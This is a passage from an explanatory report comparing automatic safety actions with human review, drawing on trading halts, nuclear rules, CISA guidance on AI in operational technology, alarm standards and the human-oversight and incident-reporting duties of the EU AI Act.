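Another limit would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index had fallen 7%, but it may not have triggered because its data were out of date. The official index fell by only 5.2%, while a fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC report's summary, explains that the index used the previous trading day's closing prices for NYSE shares that had not yet opened there. It isn't clear that a market-wide halt would have helped. Some market makers told the NYSE that they held back partly because they feared one, so a limit can affect behavior even if it never triggers.

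Regulators and exchanges changed the halts in several steps:

- **April 2016.** The SEC (2016) changed the starting point for the bands when a security has no opening trade. They now normally use the previous day's closing price.
- **January 2017.** Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) requires a pause to last until the security's main exchange reopens trading, unless a technical fault prevents it from doing so. Previously, other exchanges could resume after ten minutes. Trading also can't restart without price bands. The exchanges expected these changes to reduce repeated pauses.
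- **April 2019.** Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) approved an end to the doubled bands at the opening. The Security Traders Association supported this, although it expected that there could be more pauses before 9:45.

The 2017 change allows longer pauses in order to have fewer of them. This makes sense if many repeat halts happened because trading had restarted before enough buyers and sellers had returned. Similarly, an automated security response could reconnect an isolated computer only after checking that the original problem is gone, instead of reconnecting it after a fixed time and isolating it again a minute later. This check would prolong some wrong isolations, so it conflicts with automatic expiry. Expiry seems better when the alert is doubtful and the action is mild, but a check seems better once someone has confirmed the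 attack.

In May 2026, the exchanges proposed temporary price bands for overnight trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes bands that would generally extend 20% beyond two reference prices, the official closing price and a price from 7:45 p.m., because either one alone could be out of date or unrepresentative. The exchanges acknowledge that the bands could sometimes prevent prices from reflecting real news. In that case, the main exchange could suspend trading in the security until the overnight session ended, when more people would be available to trade.

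## Laws, standards and official guidance on automatic action and human checks

The UK's nuclear regulator expects the systems that protect a reactor from fast faults to start without waiting for a person. Engineers have analysed and tested these systems for one specific job. In other industries, nine government agencies advise against letting AI control equipment with no person involved. Their advice doesn't contradict the nuclear rule, as it concerns AI models, whose mistakes are harder to predict. In both cases, the time available matters, and so does the strength of the evidence that the machine or the person will respond correctly.

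### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains principle ESS.8 to its inspectors. The principle covers "fast-acting faults (typically less than 30 minutes)", for which safety systems "should be initiated automatically" and "no human intervention should then be necessary" for the systems to work.

A second principle, ESS.9, covers faults that eventually need human action. The plant's owner must show that the automatic system can cope alone until then, normally for about 30 minutes. An emergency cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last that long.

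International rules are similar. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires automatic protection where a fault needs "prompt and reliable action" and allows manual action where it doesn't. Its guidance on safety analysis suggests assuming that operators need at least 30 minutes to act from the control room, or 60 minutes elsewhere in the plant. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, also uses 30 minutes for existing reactors but counts from the start of the fault, whereas the 30 minutes in the British ONR guide start when operators learn of it. If operators learned of a fault from an alarm five minutes after it began, they could have 25 minutes left to act under WENRA's rule and 30 under ONR's.

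The reasoning behind the figure is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding and they don't yet understand the situation. A fixed period requires designers to build safety systems that can cope until it ends. The figure doesn't come from measurements of operators, and ONR acknowledges that no systematic analysis supports it and that the time people need depends on the plant and the fault.

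Under the rule, operators may also start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a current signal. Cancelling a necessary shutdown could release radiation, which is worse than the possible expense of an unnecessary one.

In a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR still asks designers to minimise false activations. The draft merges ESS.8 and ESS.9. It keeps the 30 minutes for power reactors but counts them from the fault, as WENRA does.

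The same measurement can require an operator's response at one level and an automatic response at the next. In an example from ONR, a "High" alarm warns of an undesirable trend that the operator can correct while the plant is still within its normal operating range. A "High High" alarm means the plant has left that range and needs a prompt response, so a safety system acts automatically.

### Proving that operators have enough time

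If a plant's safety depends on an operator's action, its owner must show that the operator can finish in time. For the faults a plant must be designed to withstand, ONR describes a calculation with four steps:

1. Engineers model the fault to find when the alarm will appear and the latest time at which the safety system can start and still work.
2. Specialists estimate how long operators need to notice the problem, diagnose it and plan a response. They can use task analysis, simulation or observation.
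3. The analysis assumes that operators do nothing until 30 minutes after the alarm, or until they are ready if that is later.
4. It adds the time needed to carry out the action and compares the total with the deadline from step 1.

The three invented faults below show how this works. All times are in minutes after the alarm, and the action itself takes eight minutes.

| | Slow fault | Confusing fault | Fast fault |
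|---|---|---|---|
| Operators are ready to act | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| Analysis assumes they begin | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Analysis assumes they finish | 38 | 48 | 38 |
| Latest time for the safety system to start | 60 | 50 | 25 |
| Result | 22 minutes to spare | 2 minutes to spare | Too late |

The operators would probably deal with the fast fault by minute 20, but the designer can't rely on that and should make the response automatic. For the confusing fault, two minutes is a small margin for an estimate of human behaviour, so an inspector would probably ask for better evidence or a design change.

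Having enough time doesn't guarantee a correct response. Where an older plant relies on faster human action, ONR expects an unambiguous alarm, a simple action, feedback on whether it worked and regular training in making the decision. WENRA requires crews to practise such actions regularly in a full-scale simulator.

The regulator sometimes accepts quick human action. A crane driver at a nuclear site may be able to respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, the signal is clear and the right response is always to stop. These conditions are also a useful test for human review of AI alerts. An analyst woken at 3 a.m. to approve the isolation of a server has a simple action to take, but isn't already involved in the task and may find the evidence hard to interpret.

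The nuclear rules require automatic action, but they don't make it easy to use AI for it. Under the draft British principles, designers should avoid complexity, have software independently assessed and, where practical, demonstrate physically that a safety system works under fault conditions. This evidence would be hard to provide for a large AI model that can fail in unfamiliar situations.

### AI in factories, utilities and power grids

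In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, including Australia's ASD, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of this equipment "without a human in the loop". When an AI system controls equipment directly, a problem can get worse before operators notice it. The agencies think large language models in particular "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

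The guidance still allows fast automatic protection, because it mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents. A chemical plant could use an AI model to warn operators of a developing fault and rely on a conventional safety system to shut the process down automatically.

The agencies also advise owners to:

- find out how often the model raises false positives, and compare this with the base rate of real events
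- set thresholds for returning to a system without AI when the model performs badly
- train operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or what they can see and hear

The guidance doesn't give acceptable values for any of these. In its fictional generator example, the company limits data traffic to 80% of network capacity and wants to cut downtime by 25%, but requires only that false alarms be "rare".

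Suppose a model checks 200 generators once a day and catches all ten failures that occur in a year. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also raise about 73 false alarms, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. To use this requirement in a contract, a company would need to specify a minimum precision or a maximum number of false alarms.

The guidance is voluntary, and it also does not specify how much AI control is too much, how quickly a person must be able to intervene or who decides when to stop using the model. The agencies note that current AI standards mostly address office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

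North American reliability standards for power grids already require both automatic action and human operators. When demand exceeds supply, a grid's frequency can fall too quickly for a control room to respond, so PRC-006 requires programmes that automatically disconnect some customers when the frequency drops too far. PER-003 requires certified operators in important control-room positions. Neither standard was written to cover whether an AI model may disconnect a power line. The December 2025 guidance advises grid operators on that question but sets no rule specific to their control rooms.

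### How many alarms an operator can handle

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, have more detailed standards for alarms, mainly the American ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. Both define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that requires no response should not be an alarm.

Engineers following these standards review each proposed alarm and record its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the correct response and the time available. This gives them the content for the written response sheets described earlier. Operators then need training in those responses.

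ISA-18.2 suggests that an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable for one operator, and that about two in that time is the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood. Even after automatic blocking, each of the nine people at the Illinois supercomputing centre would have received an alert about every 19 seconds if they all worked an eight-hour shift every day. That is roughly 32 times the acceptable rate, although the standard doesn't apply to security teams.

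A plant should measure the precision of its alarms as well as their rate. A plant with one alarm an hour would easily meet the target even if every alarm were false.

The standards also require staff to review and authorise changes to alarms before making them. With conventional alarms, this might mean checking a new temperature limit. Retraining an AI model or rewriting its instructions could change thousands of alerts without anyone adjusting a limit, so a company should put these changes through the same review.

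*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, treats an operator as part of the safety-related system if safety depends on the operator's actions. A company that relies on a reviewer to prevent accidents should therefore test the reviewer's performance as well as the equipment.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed general rules on human oversight of AI. They apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. European Commission's *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do, including:

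- notice when the system is behaving unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't generally require human review before an action. A system that acts at once could comply if someone can understand it, interrupt it and reverse its output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because pairs who shared a display in Skitka's experiment did no better than people working alone.

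Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), some providers, including those whose system runs on their own general-purpose model, will report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

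On a literal reading, the word "irreversible" excludes many mistakes from the reporting requirement. If an AI system wrongly cut power to a town and engineers restored it three hours later, the provider might not have to report the disruption unless it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment. Regulators could therefore miss smaller wrongful shutdowns that might have warned of a disaster.

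### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. A model that schedules pump maintenance only to save money would normally fall outside the definition, but it could qualify if a wrong schedule might contaminate drinking water.

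The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component but excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The software that isolated the engineer's account in the opening example would therefore probably not be covered by these oversight rules. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if a mistaken isolation at a water plant could endanger people.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines base the classification on the system's intended purpose. This is sensible because a company could otherwise avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

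The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, partly because technical standards were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the duties for infrastructure would have begun.

| Type of high-risk system | When the main duties apply |
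|---|---|
| Safety components in the listed infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Through separate machinery rules, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

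A private water company could install a high-risk system in November 2027 and avoid these duties for as long as the system's design did not change significantly. AI products often receive frequent updates, so how long the company could avoid the duties would depend on which updates count as significant design changes.

The postponement does not mention Article 73, which requires incident reporting for high-risk systems. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little effect on infrastructure before then.

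The same law also weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

### Who answers for a wrong action

These rules place most duties on organisations, not on individual operators. A British nuclear licence makes the licensee responsible for working safety systems, written instructions, training and qualified staff. Under the AI Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must choose and support those people. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

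Suppose an AI system at a water company wrongly closes a valve. If a faulty update caused the mistake, the vendor would be the obvious party to investigate first. If the company had ignored the vendor's instructions or left one untrained operator to watch 20 sites, it would bear much of the responsibility. Blaming the operator would be fair only if they had a clear warning, enough time and the authority to act.

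A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, someone injured by defective alert software could claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a factory's lost production, so a business harmed by a wrong shutdown would usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

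CISA and its partners recommend that contracts require vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and to warn customers if they discover that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. They also recommend that the customer control when those features are switched off. The AI's actions should be logged under a separate identity so that an investigator can tell whether the AI or a person took an action, such as closing a valve.

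Clearly assigning these roles would not prevent every failure. A duty to train and support the official reviewers would not have kept the police away from Kenwood High School, because those reviewers had already cancelled the alert.

### Whether mandatory oversight becomes a formality

Critics of these rules doubt that a person with a stop button will use it when necessary. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and does too little about the designs and working conditions that cause automation bias. In Skitka's experiments, an instruction to verify everything had no measurable effect, which supports this criticism.

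*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a concern that people may judge AI decisions poorly because they can't see how the model reached them. If so, requiring human review could make a weak system look safer than it is.

Article 26 requires that reviewers have authority and support as well as awareness. A regulator could reasonably decide that a reviewer with five seconds for each alert has no real support, and require the company to hire more reviewers or send each one fewer alerts. The rule's strength would then depend on whether regulators inspect working conditions or only read the company's policy.

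They could also test the reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of choosing between checklists, which are cheap but may reveal little, and experiments, which take more work. A basic experiment need not be large. If reviewers stop 90% of wrong actions, the chance that they stop 29 test cases in a row is

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

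or just under 5%. A team that stops all 29 has therefore given fairly good evidence that it stops more than 90% of wrong actions of that kind. The test should also include correct actions, since a team that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may check them more carefully than usual.

The researcher Ben Green has proposed going further by requiring institutions to justify their use of an algorithm and evaluate it before they adopt it. Nuclear regulators already require something similar for human actions. A plant's owner who relies on an operator to respond has to show how long the response takes and why it is reliable. This seems a better model for AI oversight than a general duty to be aware of bias, although it would be too much work for alerts where a mistake does little harm.

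There is little direct evidence that any of these rules work. The AI Act's oversight duties have no enforcement record because they don't yet apply. The nuclear rule has been in use for longer, but serious accidents are too rare to show whether 30 minutes is better than 20 or 40. Infrastructure companies in the EU have about a year before their duties begin, which is enough time to run the 29-case test and publish the results.
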